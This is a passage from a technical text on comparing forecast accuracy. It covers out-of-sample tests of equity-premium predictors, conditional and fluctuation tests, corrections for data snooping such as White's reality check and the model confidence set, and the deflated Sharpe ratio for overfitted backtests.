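| All predictors together | 13.81% | −139.03% |

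The regression with all predictors fits past data better than any other in the table but forecasts by far the worst, with a root mean squared error about 6 percentage points a year higher than the benchmark's.

One predictor outside the table did much better because of leakage. Martin Lettau and Sydney Ludvigson built it from consumption, wealth and income, using coefficients they estimated on the full sample, and its out-of-sample $R^2$ was 16.78 percent. When Welch and Goyal re-estimated the coefficients each year using only the data available by then, the $R^2$ fell to −4.33 percent.

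The Clark-West argument implies that a negative out-of-sample $R^2$ does not show that a predictor is useless. Welch and Goyal had 134 years of data for the dividend-price ratio and trained on the first 20, so $\rho$ is about 0.15. For a useless predictor, Hansen and Timmermann's formula then gives an average MSE-$F$ of −1.9, which means a squared error about 1.7 percent above the benchmark's. The dividend-price ratio's squared error was about 1.2 percent above the benchmark's, before the adjustment for the number of coefficients, so its MSE-$F$ is about −1.4. That is slightly better than the average for a useless predictor, but too far below the 10 percent significance threshold of almost exactly zero to count as evidence of predictive power.

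Welch and Goyal used MSE-$F$ with bootstrap thresholds, so their significance tests allow for this handicap. Only one predictor in the table, the share of stock in all new securities, was significant out of sample. They also warn that a model can lose to the benchmark and still be significant, because these are ultimately tests of whether the slope is zero. For example, in their forecasts of the premium over the next five years, the dividend-price ratio had an out-of-sample $R^2$ of −1.19 percent but was significant at the 10 percent level.

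Their critics argued that out-of-sample tests have too little power to detect such weak relationships. Welch and Goyal replied that the test should be used to check regressions that already look significant in sample. They simulated a stable relationship like the one estimated for the book-to-market ratio. When the in-sample result was significant, the out-of-sample test detected the relationship 67 percent of the time.

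They also pointed to the timing of the failures, which is a stronger argument than the negative averages. Estimation noise shrinks as the training window expands, so models that were true but hard to estimate should have forecast poorly at first and then improved. Most did the opposite, which estimation noise cannot explain. Many owed their success to the oil shock of 1973 to 1975 and forecast badly afterwards. Even the one significant predictor in the table had an out-of-sample $R^2$ of −15.33 percent over the last 30 years of the data.

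John Campbell and Samuel Thompson suggested improving some of the models by replacing any negative forecast with zero because, they argued, no reasonable investor would expect stocks to return less than a safe asset. When Welch and Goyal tried this on monthly data, it changed the dividend-price ratio's forecast in about a third of the months and raised its out-of-sample $R^2$ from −0.30 to 0.17 percent. After such changes, four of the 18 monthly predictors were significant both in sample and out of sample.

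The zero limit works by reducing the damage from badly estimated coefficients, the same noise that Clark and West subtract. An investor can apply the limit in advance, whereas the Clark-West adjustment only corrects a score afterwards. The adjusted test is the right one for finding out whether dividends contain any information about future returns, but the adjustment would have earned nothing for an investor who had to choose a forecast each January.

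*A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) repeated the exercise with data to the end of 2021 and added 29 variables that 26 later papers had proposed. More than a third of the new variables were no longer significant even in sample, and half of the rest forecast poorly out of sample. A small number still performed reasonably well. A summary of an earlier version, *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II* (Welch, Goyal and Zafirov), adds a check that does not depend on any out-of-sample threshold: a good predictor should have similar coefficients in the two halves of the sample.

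## Which forecast should be used next?

A forecaster should use the method she expects to have the lower loss given the data she has now. This may not be the method with the better model, and the best choice may change with economic conditions. The nested-model tests described so far do not show which method to use, because they only test whether a larger model's extra coefficients are zero.

### True coefficients and estimated ones

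Two methods can be equally accurate in two senses. Write $\hat{y}^{(i)}(\beta_i)$ for the forecast from model $i$ with coefficients $\beta_i$. If $\beta_i^*$ are the true values, or the best possible ones for a wrong model, the **population null** is

$$H_0: E\left[L\left(y_{t+h}, \hat{y}^{(1)}(\beta_1^*)\right) - L\left(y_{t+h}, \hat{y}^{(2)}(\beta_2^*)\right)\right] = 0$$

The **finite-sample null** replaces them with $\hat{\beta}_{i,t}$, the estimates the forecaster has at origin $t$:

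$$H_0: E\left[L\left(y_{t+h}, \hat{y}^{(1)}(\hat{\beta}_{1,t})\right) - L\left(y_{t+h}, \hat{y}^{(2)}(\hat{\beta}_{2,t})\right)\right] = 0$$

West's framework and the Clark-West adjustment concern the population null.

For example, suppose GDP growth equals a constant, plus 0.2 times an interest-rate spread, plus noise with a variance of 4. The spread has a variance of 1, so it explains about 1 percent of the variation in growth. Leaving the spread out of the model adds $0.2^2 = 0.04$ to the expected squared error, while including it adds about $4/R$ because its coefficient must be estimated from $R$ observations.

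With 60 observations, the larger model's extra error is 0.067 and the smaller model's is 0.04, so the larger model forecasts worse even though it is true, as model B did earlier with 40 observations. Both nulls are false here, one in favor of the larger model and the other in favor of the smaller. The two models forecast equally well at about 100 observations. In general, a predictor that explains a share $s$ of the variance needs roughly $1/s$ observations before including it improves the forecast.

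### A window that never grows

Giacomini and White found a simple way to test the finite-sample null. They fix the length $R$ of the rolling window and let only the number of test forecasts grow.

A fixed-length estimation window avoids the problem with nested models, whose loss differential otherwise shrinks to zero as the estimates improve. With a window of 60 quarters, the estimation error in the spread's coefficient adds 0.067 to the expected loss at the thousandth origin, as it did at the first. The differential therefore keeps a positive variance, and the ordinary DM statistic is approximately normal in large samples.

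The argument does not require the estimates to converge, so it covers both nested and non-nested models. It also covers Bayesian and nonparametric methods, as long as each forecast uses at most the latest $R$ observations. The behaviour of the data can change over time, but the data cannot follow a random walk.

The theory excludes expanding windows because their estimation error vanishes as the sample grows. Clark and McCracken add that the theory requires a window short relative to the test period, and that there is little evidence on how short it should be.

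In their simulations, one-sided tests, which reject only if the larger model forecasts better, rejected somewhat too rarely. The shortfall was worse with rolling windows, which the theory covers, than with expanding ones. The rejection rate also fell as the test period grew relative to the window, although it should have moved closer to the intended size.

An example from Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, may explain part of this. It compares model A, which always forecasts zero, with model B, which averages the last $R$ observations. If the true constant is $1/\sqrt{R}$ times the standard deviation of the noise, the two are equally accurate on average. Successive averages share most of their observations, so the differentials are slightly correlated across all $R$ lags. With normal noise, the ratio of the true long-run variance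 to the ordinary variance is

$$\frac{4R^2 + 6R}{8R^2 + 2}$$

For $R = 100$ this is 0.51, and a two-sided test that uses the ordinary variance rejects about 0.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. A correction with a few lags barely helps, because the correlation is small at each lag and extends over many lags.

Skewed noise can have the opposite effect. In Zhu and Timmermann's simulations with strongly skewed noise, a 10-period window and 200 forecasts, the uncorrected test rejected a true null 17.1 percent of the time, and a DM test with a standard correction did so 14.5 percent of the time. Splitting the test period into two blocks and running a t-test on the two averages lowered the rate to 5.1 percent, but the threshold for a t-test on two numbers is 12.7, so this version must have very little power.

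Fixed windows cause a worse problem. Suppose model B estimates its constant once, from 100 observations, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. If the true constant is 0.2, the two models are equally accurate on average over all possible training samples, but the forecaster has only one. If that sample's average is 0.3, B's error of 0.1 in the constant adds 0.01 to its expected squared error, while A's error of 0.2 adds 0.04. B therefore has the lower expected squared error in every later period, and the DM statistic grows without limit as the test period lengthens.

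McCracken's *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (2020) gives a counterexample in which the test statistic diverges with probability 1 even though the null hypothesis is true. Based on simulations in his earlier paper, *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Some Simulation Evidence* (2019), he advised against using fixed windows for these tests.

### Weak predictors and expanding windows

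Clark and McCracken (2009), in *Nested Forecast Model Comparisons*, test the finite-sample null for nested regressions and allow expanding windows. They assume that the extra coefficients shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{R}$ as the sample grows. This keeps the forecast error from omitting a predictor comparable to the error from estimating its coefficient, even in large samples. The assumption is not meant to describe how real coefficients behave.

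For one extra predictor with variance $\sigma_x^2$, and one-step forecasts whose errors have a constant variance $\sigma^2$, the two models are equally accurate over the test period if

$$P\beta^2\sigma_x^2 = \sigma^2 \ln\left(1 + \frac{P}{R}\right)$$

The left side is the total increase in forecast error from omitting the predictor, and the right side is the total increase from estimating its coefficient. In the growth example, with 60 quarters to train on and 60 to test on, the two sides are equal when the coefficient is 0.215. At that value, the larger model forecasts worse than the smaller one until about quarter 87 and better afterwards.

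The thresholds come from a version of the fixed-regressor bootstrap. The researcher generates artificial series in which the extra coefficient has this break-even size instead of zero, as in the original method. MSE-$F$ then averages about zero, compared with −0.69 for an even split under the population null, so the larger model has to forecast better for its improvement to be significant.

Clark and McCracken proved the method valid for one extra predictor, and for several extra predictors if the forecasts are one step ahead and the errors have constant variance. In their simulations, it rejected a true null hypothesis about as often as it should at short horizons, but somewhat too often at long ones.

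### Predicting which forecast will win

Equal accuracy on average can hide a pattern that a forecaster could use. Giacomini and White therefore also test for **equal conditional predictive ability**:

$$H_0: E\left[d_{t+h} \mid \mathcal{F}_t\right] = 0$$

$\mathcal{F}_t$ is everything known at the forecast origin. If this null is true, nobody can tell in advance which forecast will have the lower loss.

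*Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020), a review of methods for power markets, presents the conditional test as the DM regression with extra variables, all known at the origin:

$$d_{t+1} = \alpha' h_t + e_{t+1}$$

Here $h_t$ contains a constant and, for example, the latest differential or an indicator of the business cycle.

Suppose a researcher has 40 one-quarter-ahead loss differentials. For eight of them, the latest growth figure published by the forecast origin was negative. Forecast 2's loss was lower by 2.0 on average in those eight quarters, and forecast 1's was lower by 0.5 on average in the other 32. Within each group, the differentials have a variance of 2.

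1. The overall mean is (8 × 2.0 − 32 × 0.5)/40 = 0, so the DM statistic is exactly zero.
2. She regresses the differentials on a constant and an indicator for negative growth. The fitted values are 2.0 and −0.5.
3. The squared fitted values add up to 8 × 4 + 32 × 0.25 = 40, and the squared residuals to 80. The regression explains 40/120, or one third, of the total sum of squares.
4. She multiplies this share by the number of forecasts, which gives 13.3. If the null is true, the result has approximately a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are variables in $h_t$. For two variables the 5 percent threshold is 5.99, so she rejects.

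This shortcut assumes that the differentials are equally variable in good times and bad. A version without that assumption gives 8.9 and also rejects. For longer horizons, the variance estimate has to allow for overlap, as in the DM test.

To choose the next forecast, she puts the current values $h_T$ into the fitted regression and uses forecast 2 if

$$\hat{\alpha}'h_T > c$$

and forecast 1 otherwise. The threshold $c$ is hers to set, and zero is the natural choice if switching costs nothing. In the example she uses forecast 2 after a negative growth figure and forecast 1 at other times. An indicator built from official recession dates would leak, because those dates come out months later.

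The test result depends on which variables the forecaster includes in $h_t$. Leaving out the relevant variable may leave the test with no power, and adding many irrelevant ones reduces its power. In Giacomini and White's own simulations, the test rejected a true null hypothesis about as often as intended.

They also applied the test to forecasts of eight monthly US series, made using 146 candidate predictors. For the four price indexes, the methods' forecasts were indistinguishable in accuracy from those of a simple autoregression. For the four measures of real activity, Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls coefficients towards preset values, did best.

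### Can the conditional null be true?

Zhu and Timmermann's main objection is that the conditional null is almost never true. Under squared error, the differential factors into

$$d_{t+1} = \left(\hat{y}^{(1)} + \hat{y}^{(2)} - 2y_{t+1}\right)\left(\hat{y}^{(1)} - \hat{y}^{(2)}\right)$$

Both forecasts are known at the origin. If they differ, the expected loss differential is zero only if the expected outcome lies exactly halfway between them. For this to hold at every origin, the expected outcome would have to shift with the estimation errors in the forecasts.

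Models A and B are equally accurate on average when the true constant is 0.2, the noise has a standard deviation of 2 and the rolling window is 100, so the average null is true. The conditional null is false because B's expected lead depends on its current average $m_t$. That lead is $m_t(0.4 - m_t)$, which is positive when $m_t$ is between 0 and 0.4, about 68 percent of the time. The rest of the time A is better, by enough to cancel B's lead on average.

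Giacomini and White knew about the halfway condition and used it to generate the data for their simulations. McCracken later constructed an example in which the null holds, in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Existence, Size, and Power* (2020), but stressed how unlikely this is in practice. He also found that the test can have the right size but typically has low power.

The objection weakens the test more than the regression. If the null is false almost by construction, whether the test rejects it depends mainly on how much data the researcher has. A forecaster can still use the predicted differential if she checks how precisely she has estimated it. In the example, the recession lead of 2.0 has a standard error of about 0.5, but it comes from only eight quarters.

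### Leads that change over time

The conditional test requires the researcher to name a variable that predicts which forecast will be more accurate. If she cannot, she can look for periods when one forecast was more accurate than the other. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, recommends such local measures over averages over the whole sample, because predictors that help in one period often fail in another.

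She also warns against testing for breaks in a model's coefficients instead, because such breaks are neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in forecasting performance. In the growth example, suppose the coefficient on the spread stays at 0.2 but the variance of the noise falls from 4 to 1. With a 60-quarter window, the expected squared error added by estimating the coefficient drops from 0.067 to 0.017, below the 0.04 added by leaving the spread out. The larger model becomes more accurate than the smaller one although no coefficient has changed.

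The **fluctuation test**, from Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, calculates a DM-type statistic over a window that moves through the test period. If the window contains $m$ differentials, the statistic at each position is

$$F = \frac{1}{\hat{\sigma}\sqrt{m}}\sum_{j \in \text{window}} d_j$$

where $\hat{\sigma}^2$ is the long-run variance, usually estimated from the whole test period. The researcher plots $F$ over time and rejects equal accuracy if it ever leaves a band around zero. The band is wider than ±1.96 because she is looking at many windows. For a window covering 30 percent of the test period, it is about ±3.0. Giacomini and Rossi also propose a test for a single date at which the lead changes hands.

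Suppose forecast 2's expected loss is 1 lower than forecast 1's for 40 quarters and 1 higher for the next 40, and the noise in the loss difference has a variance of 1. The DM statistic is about zero. With a window of 24 quarters and no lags in the variance estimate, $F$ reaches about 3.5 in the first half and −3.5 in the second, so the fluctuation test rejects equal accuracy.

This result can fail if the variance estimate includes three lags with triangular weights. The switch is then included in the estimated noise, and $F$ stays below about 2.5 however large the two leads are. Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, propose applying standard tests for structural breaks to the loss differentials instead. Changing volatility can also distort the fluctuation test, and *Robust Inference under Time-Varying Volatility* corrects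 for this with a bootstrap that preserves the periods of high volatility.

Stock returns are the best-known case of a forecasting advantage that comes and goes. David Rapach, Jack Strauss and Guofu Zhou averaged the forecasts of many regressions and found that returns were predictable in recessions. Other studies that Rossi reviews found predictability in only a few subperiods, and oil prices stopped being useful predictors after the 1970s. Paye found that economic variables predicted the volatility of stock returns mainly around the start of recessions.

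An investor would find this hard to exploit, because she has to recognise a recession while it is happening and the evidence comes from a few recessions with different causes.

### Should the choice depend on a 5 percent test?

Many researchers keep the simpler model unless a test rejects equal accuracy at the 5 percent level. Kunst (2003), in *Testing for Relative Predictive Accuracy*, argues that this is a mistake, because a forecaster has to choose something to use next quarter and a more complex model is usually little extra work. She therefore has no reason to favor the simpler model by default, and a test that fails to reject leaves her in what Kunst calls a "demilitarized zone" with no recommendation.

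The ten differentials from earlier illustrate his argument. Their mean is 1.0 with a standard error of 0.6, so it is not significantly different from zero. But if the researcher had no prior opinion and the normal approximation held, the probability that forecast 2 is better would be about 95 percent, so she would choose it if she had to pick one.

Kunst simulated comparisons between two simple models, each tested on ten forecasts. Averaged over the processes he considered, the DM test did not reject equal accuracy in about 90 percent of cases. Much of this is due to the test's low power with so few forecasts. He conceded that a bias towards simple models might sometimes improve forecasts.

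In *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, Costantini and Kunst (2018) used simulated series to study the choice between an autoregression (AR) and an ARMA model, which also uses past forecast errors. For each series, they compared the models over the second half of the data, chose one by a fixed rule, and used it to forecast the next value.

When one model was nested in the other, choosing the model with the lower error was hard to improve on. That rule behaves like a test with a size of 15 to 20 percent. Akaike's criterion, which adds an extra coefficient if its t-statistic exceeds $\sqrt{2}$, is equivalent to a test with a size of about 16 percent. Adding a 5 percent test with correct thresholds helped in series of 50 observations if the extra coefficient was zero or close to it, but most of the benefit was gone at 100 observations. The Giacomini-White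 test was too conservative and hardly ever chose the ARMA model.

Two other designs imitate real data. The table shows the mean squared error of the final forecast, with the growth figures multiplied by 10,000.

| Rule | US growth, 100 obs. | US growth, 200 obs. | UK inflation, 100 obs. | UK inflation, 200 obs. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always AR | 1.115 | 1.037 | 0.174 | 0.183 |
| Always ARMA | 1.133 | 1.044 | 0.197 | 0.206 |
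| Lower error in the test period | 1.113 | 1.041 | 0.183 | 0.191 |
| ARMA only if the DM test rejects | 1.112 | 1.038 | 0.181 | 0.183 |
| ARMA only if the Giacomini-White test rejects | 1.114 | 1.040 | 0.175 | 0.183 |
| Akaike's criterion | 1.131 | 1.041 | 0.177 | 0.190 |

Costantini and Kunst conclude that adding a significance test does not systematically improve forecasts. They also write that the DM test made the inflation forecasts worse, but in their own figures it made them slightly better, by up to 4 percent.

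The gain probably has little to do with the test picking the right model for a particular series. The AR model was better on average in both designs, so any rule that favours it does well. With 200 observations of inflation, the DM rule chose the AR model 99 percent of the time. In the growth design with 100 observations, the rule with the test beat the rule without it in 123 series and lost in 122.

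A forecaster who has good reason to expect the simpler model to forecast better can favor it, but the 5 percent significance level is an arbitrary choice for how strongly to favor it. If changing methods costs money, she can include that cost in the threshold $c$ in Giacomini and White's rule and switch when the predicted gain exceeds $c$.

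## What happens when many models, splits or dates are tried?

A 5 percent test has its intended size only if a researcher runs it once. If she tries many models, sample splits or stopping dates and reports the best result, the chance of a false discovery can be several times higher. To correct for this, she has to compare that result with the best one that chance alone would produce over the whole search.

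Suppose she compares 20 rivals with a benchmark, none of them is better than the benchmark, and their results are independent. Each passes a one-sided 5 percent test with probability 0.05, so the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

With 100 rivals it is over 99 percent.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent significance level by the number of tests. With 20 rivals, each must pass at the 0.25 percent level, which raises the threshold from 1.645 to 2.81 standard errors. If a rival's true lead is 2.5 standard errors, this reduces the test's power to detect it from 80 percent to 38 percent. The correction is also too strict when the rivals are similar, because 20 near-copies of one model would produce a false winner only about 5 percent of the time without it.

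### The reality check

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, proposed a test that accounts for similarities between models. Data snooping means using the same data more than once to choose or test a model. White compares it to a newsletter scam in which a swindler tells half of his readers that the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall, then writes again only to those who received the correct forecast. If he starts with 1,024 readers, 32 will have received five correct forecasts after five weeks.

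Let $\bar{d}_k$ be the mean loss differential between the benchmark and rival $k$, with positive values favouring the rival. The null hypothesis is that even the best rival is no better than the benchmark:

$$H_0: \max_k E[d_k] \leq 0$$

The test works as follows:

1. Find the rival with the largest mean differential and multiply that mean by $\sqrt{P}$. This is the test statistic.
2. Build an artificial test period of $P$ dates. Start at a random date, then either continue to the next date or, with probability $q$, jump to a new random date. The runs of consecutive dates, which average $1/q$ in length, preserve the serial correlation.
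3. Calculate every rival's mean differential over these dates, and subtract its actual mean. This imposes the null, because each rival's lead now averages zero.
4. Take the largest of the results and multiply it by $\sqrt{P}$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 500 times. The p-value is the share of these artificial maxima that exceed the real statistic.

The researcher uses the same artificial dates for every rival model, so models that do well at the same time in the real data also do well at the same time in the artificial data.

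For example, suppose the ten differentials from earlier belong to rival A, and we add a rival B. One artificial period might consist of dates 5, 6, 7, 2, 3, 5, 9, 10, 1 and 8.

| | Rival A | Rival B |
|---|---|---|
| Differentials, dates 1 to 10 | 3, −1, 2, 0, 4, −2, 1, 3, −1, 1 | 0, 2, 1, −2, 3, 0, 1, −2, 0, 1 |
| Actual mean | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Mean over the artificial dates | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Difference | 0.4 | 0.5 |

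The real statistic is $\sqrt{10} \times 1.0 = 3.16$. The artificial statistic is $\sqrt{10} \times 0.5 = 1.58$, and it comes from rival B, although B is the weaker rival in the real data. This is why adding B raises the p-value. If the differentials are uncorrelated over time and the normal approximation holds, A's one-sided p-value is 0.048 when A is tested alone and at most 0.065 when B is included in the search.

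White applied the test to daily returns on the S&P 500. He took 29 indicators that traders calculate from past prices and fitted a regression on every possible set of three, which made 3,654 models. The benchmark model predicted the average past return. He tested the models on 758 trading days, from June 1991 to May 1994.

| | Best model | Benchmark | p-value, ignoring the search | Reality check p-value |
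|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | 0.006373 | 0.006410 | 0.107 | 0.367 |
| Days with the correct direction | 54.7% | 50.8% | 0.004 | 0.204 |

The best model for direction was right on 30 more days than the benchmark. Its p-value of 0.0036 would have looked like strong evidence of skill if it had been the only model tried, but a search this large produces a lead of that size by luck about one time in five. The Bonferroni correction would have been useless, because multiplying 0.0036 by the 3,654 models tried gives about 13, and a p-value cannot exceed 1. The models' forecasts were highly correlated, so the search was very roughly equivalent to trying 60 independent models.

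White's theory does not strictly cover this example because it relies on West's assumptions, which fail when the benchmark is nested in the competing models, as it is in all 3,654 regressions here. For squared error, the test therefore probably rejects too rarely, as the DM test does for nested models.

The correction also works only if it covers every model that anyone tried on the data. Sullivan, Timmermann and White's *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* therefore expands an earlier study's 26 trading rules to the wider universe from which such rules come, and tests them on 100 years of the Dow Jones index. White's method makes it fairly easy to continue someone else's search. A second researcher needs the data, the benchmark, and the first researcher's statistic, artificial maxima and settings for generating the artificial dates, but not the first researcher's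 models. Researchers rarely publish any of this, least of all for the models that failed.

### Why bad rivals weaken the test

The reality check assumes that every rival is exactly as good as the benchmark, the case under the null hypothesis in which a rival is most likely to win by luck. It also compares raw means without dividing them by their standard errors. As a result, adding a very poor, erratic model can keep the test from detecting a good one.

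Adding a poor model to the comparison can greatly raise the reality check p-value. Suppose rival A leads the benchmark by 0.25 on average over 100 forecasts, with a standard error of 0.1, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.006. The researcher then adds rival B, which trails the benchmark by 5 with a standard error of 1. If the two are independent, the reality check p-value is 0.41. Although B performed far worse than the benchmark, the test resets its mean to zero. With a standard error of 1, B's simulated lead then exceeds A's lead of 0.25 by chance 40 percent of the time.

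Peter Hansen's test for superior predictive ability, published in 2005, makes two changes. It divides each mean by its standard error, so erratic models no longer dominate the maximum. In the example, this alone cuts the p-value from 0.41 to 0.012. The test also no longer resets the means of rivals that are clearly worse than the benchmark, so they keep their deficit in the artificial samples and almost never produce the maximum. The cutoff is a deficit of $\sqrt{2 \ln \ln P}$ standard errors, which is 1.75 for $P = 100$ forecasts. B's deficit is 5 standard errors, so its mean is not reset and the p-value returns to 0.006.

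Rejecting the null in either test shows that at least one rival beats the benchmark, but the researcher may want to know which ones do. Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf proposed a stepwise version in 2005. It rejects the null for every rival whose test statistic exceeds the threshold, removes those rivals, calculates a lower threshold for the rest, and repeats until no more rivals pass.

### The model confidence set

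Sometimes no model is a natural benchmark. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, replace the question of whether anything beats the benchmark with the question of which models could still be the best. Their procedure is an elimination contest:

1. Start with all the models.
2. Test the null that all the remaining models have the same expected loss.
3. If the test does not reject, stop. The remaining models are the **model confidence set**.
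4. If it rejects, remove the worst model and return to step 2.

One version of the test calculates a DM statistic $t_{ij}$ for every pair of remaining models and takes the largest in absolute value:

$$T_R = \max_{i,j} |t_{ij}|$$

The threshold comes from a bootstrap like White's. The model to remove is the worse one in the pair with the largest statistic. With eight models, there are 28 pairs in the first round and 21 in the second, after one model is removed.

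In large samples, if each test has a size of 5 percent, the final set contains the best model, or all the best models if several tie, with a probability of at least 95 percent. Errors do not accumulate as they normally would over a long series of tests because, with enough data, the procedure removes all the inferior models before any of the best ones. It then removes a best model only if the test wrongly rejects the null hypothesis that the remaining models are equally good, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. Otherwise, the procedure stops.

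Each model's p-value is the largest p-value from any test up to and including the round in which the model would be eliminated. The table uses the paper's illustrative numbers.

| Order of elimination | p-value of the test | Model's p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2nd | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 3rd | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 4th | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 5th | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 6th | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 7th | 0.11 | 0.11 |
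| 8th | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At the 5 percent level, the procedure removes the first four models and stops at the fifth test. The sixth test has a p-value of 0.04, but the procedure has already stopped, so the sixth model stays. At the 10 percent level, it removes the first six. A model's p-value is not the probability that it is the best model.

Uninformative data produce a large model confidence set, which Hansen and colleagues regard as a strength. A researcher who picks the model with the lowest error always gets a single model, even if 20 others could easily have ranked first.

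One of their examples is the set of regressions that best describe US interest rate policy from 1979 to 2006. They compared 25 regressions, most of them versions of the Taylor rule, which relates the central bank's interest rate to inflation and the state of the economy. The set kept only regressions that included the previous interest rate, and could not separate those from a regression that used nothing else. (They ranked the regressions by in-sample fit, because the procedure works for any measure of loss.)

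Their other example concerns a dispute over inflation forecasts. Stock and Watson had found that models based on economic activity beat a no-change forecast, while Atkeson and Ohanian had found that they did not. The two studies defined "no change" differently. Stock and Watson's benchmark repeated last month's inflation rate, and Atkeson and Ohanian's repeated the rate over the past year. In the calmer, later part of the data, the yearly version had the lowest mean squared error of all the forecasts, and the monthly version was never in the confidence set.

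A programming error affected the confidence sets in the inflation example. Hansen, Nason and Lunde (2014) explain in *Corrigendum to "The Model Confidence Set"* that the code combined one test statistic with an elimination rule designed for another, which can remove the best model too often. The comparison of mean squared errors does not depend on that code, and the interest rate example used the correct code. Hansen, Nason and Lunde recommend the version of the procedure based on $T_R$, because it gives smaller sets that still contain the best model as often as they should.

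### Searching over the split

A researcher with a single model can still search for a favorable result by choosing where the test period starts. Suppose she compares two equally accurate forecasts whose loss differentials are independent over time, once over the last 80 quarters and once over the last 40, and reports the better result. The two test statistics have a correlation of 0.71 because the test periods overlap, and the chance that at least one is significant in a one-sided 5 percent test is about 8 percent.

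Hansen and Timmermann report that, for simple linear regressions, trying every possible split can more than quadruple a 5 percent rejection rate, even if the researcher keeps a minimum amount of data on each side of the split. Searching over models raises the out-of-sample rejection rate much less. In one of their simulations, it took 4,845 useless regressions to raise the rate to 5 percent.

Readers usually cannot tell whether a researcher tried several alternatives before reporting a result. Inoue and Rossi (2011), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, list well-known exchange-rate studies with training windows of 42 to 216 observations, most of which report results for only one window. A researcher who tried several windows and reported the best is too likely to find predictability that does not exist. One who picked a single window arbitrarily may miss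 real predictability, for example because the window was long enough to mix two regimes.

Inoue and Rossi run the test for every window size in a range and combine the results. If $S(R)$ is the test statistic for a training window of $R$ observations, they use either the largest value or the average:

$$\max_{\underline{R} \leq R \leq \overline{R}} S(R) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{1}{\overline{R} - \underline{R} + 1}\sum_{R=\underline{R}}^{\overline{R}} S(R)$$

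Taking the maximum test statistic across window sizes is like reporting only the best result, so it needs a higher threshold than a single test. The average suits a researcher who has no idea which window is best. The recommended range of windows is always 15 to 85 percent of the sample, which prevents a new search over the range itself. With 120 quarters, this gives 85 tests, using windows of 18 to 102 quarters. The method works for the Diebold-Mariano (DM) test and for the tests for nested models, with different thresholds for each.

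When they applied it to exchange rates, they found much stronger evidence that economic models beat the random walk than studies that used one window. Several of the gains came from short windows, which they attribute to unstable relationships between exchange rates and the economy. The result is less useful to a forecaster than to an economist, because it shows that the models beat the random walk with some window, and a forecaster would have had to know which one beforehand.

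### Overfitted backtests

Traders try more alternatives than most forecasters, because they can simulate a strategy on past prices in seconds. They call such a simulation a **backtest** and usually judge it by the **Sharpe ratio**, the average return above a safe interest rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. A trader who runs many backtests and keeps the best strategy is likely to have found one that fits past noise. White's reality check can be used with Sharpe ratios, but it requires the returns of every strategy tried.

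David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed the **deflated Sharpe ratio** in 2014. It compares the best strategy with what a trader should expect from the luckiest of $N$ strategies without any skill. If their estimated Sharpe ratios are independent and normally distributed around zero with variance $V$, the largest is on average about

$$SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) + \gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right]$$

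Here $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is the Euler-Mascheroni constant, $e \approx 2.718$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ gives the value that a standard normal variable stays below with the stated probability. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

$$DSR = \Phi\left(\frac{(SR - SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1 - \gamma_3 SR + \frac{\gamma_4 - 1}{4}SR^2}}\right)$$

where $SR$ is the best strategy's Sharpe ratio per period, $T$ is the number of returns, $\gamma_3$ is their skewness and $\gamma_4$ their kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme returns occur. A lopsided risk of large losses lowers the result, as do frequent extreme returns. The usual requirement is a value above 0.95.

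Suppose a trader tests 100 independent strategies on five years of daily data, and the best has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5. The estimate for a strategy with no skill has a standard error of about 0.45, so this result would be highly significant if the trader had tested only one strategy (p = 0.0004). But the best of 100 strategies with no skill is expected to reach about 1.13. With normally distributed returns, the deflated Sharpe ratio, which accounts for the number of strategies tested, is 0.79, below the usual threshold of 0.95.

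The same strategy passes, with a value of 0.96, if the trader reports only ten backtests. An investor who sees only the final strategy cannot check how many were run. Counting is difficult even for an honest trader, because many backtests are small variations on one idea. López de Prado suggests grouping the strategies whose returns move together and counting the groups.

The 0.95 requirement is also much stricter than an ordinary 5 percent test of the maximum. If all 100 strategies are useless and independent, the best one meets the requirement only about 0.15 percent of the time. The ordinary test would need a Sharpe ratio of only 1.47, so the strategy in the example would just pass it. The deflated Sharpe ratio in effect tests whether the strategy's true Sharpe ratio is above the luck threshold of 1.13, not just above zero.

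### Looking again as forecasts accumulate

The DM test's threshold of 1.96 is meant for a single test at a date chosen in advance. Someone who monitors two forecasts in real time may instead rerun the test as each new loss differential arrives and stop when it rejects. If she tests at several evenly spaced dates and the differentials are independent, her chance of at least one false rejection is higher than with a single test.

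| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false rejection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

If she goes on testing forever, she is certain to reject eventually.

An **e-value** avoids this problem. It is a quantity that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if the null is true. The easiest way to build one is to imagine betting against the null. The researcher starts with $1, and before each outcome she chooses how much to stake on forecast 2 having the lower loss. Her money after period $t$ is

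$$W_t = W_{t-1}(1 + \lambda_t d_t)$$

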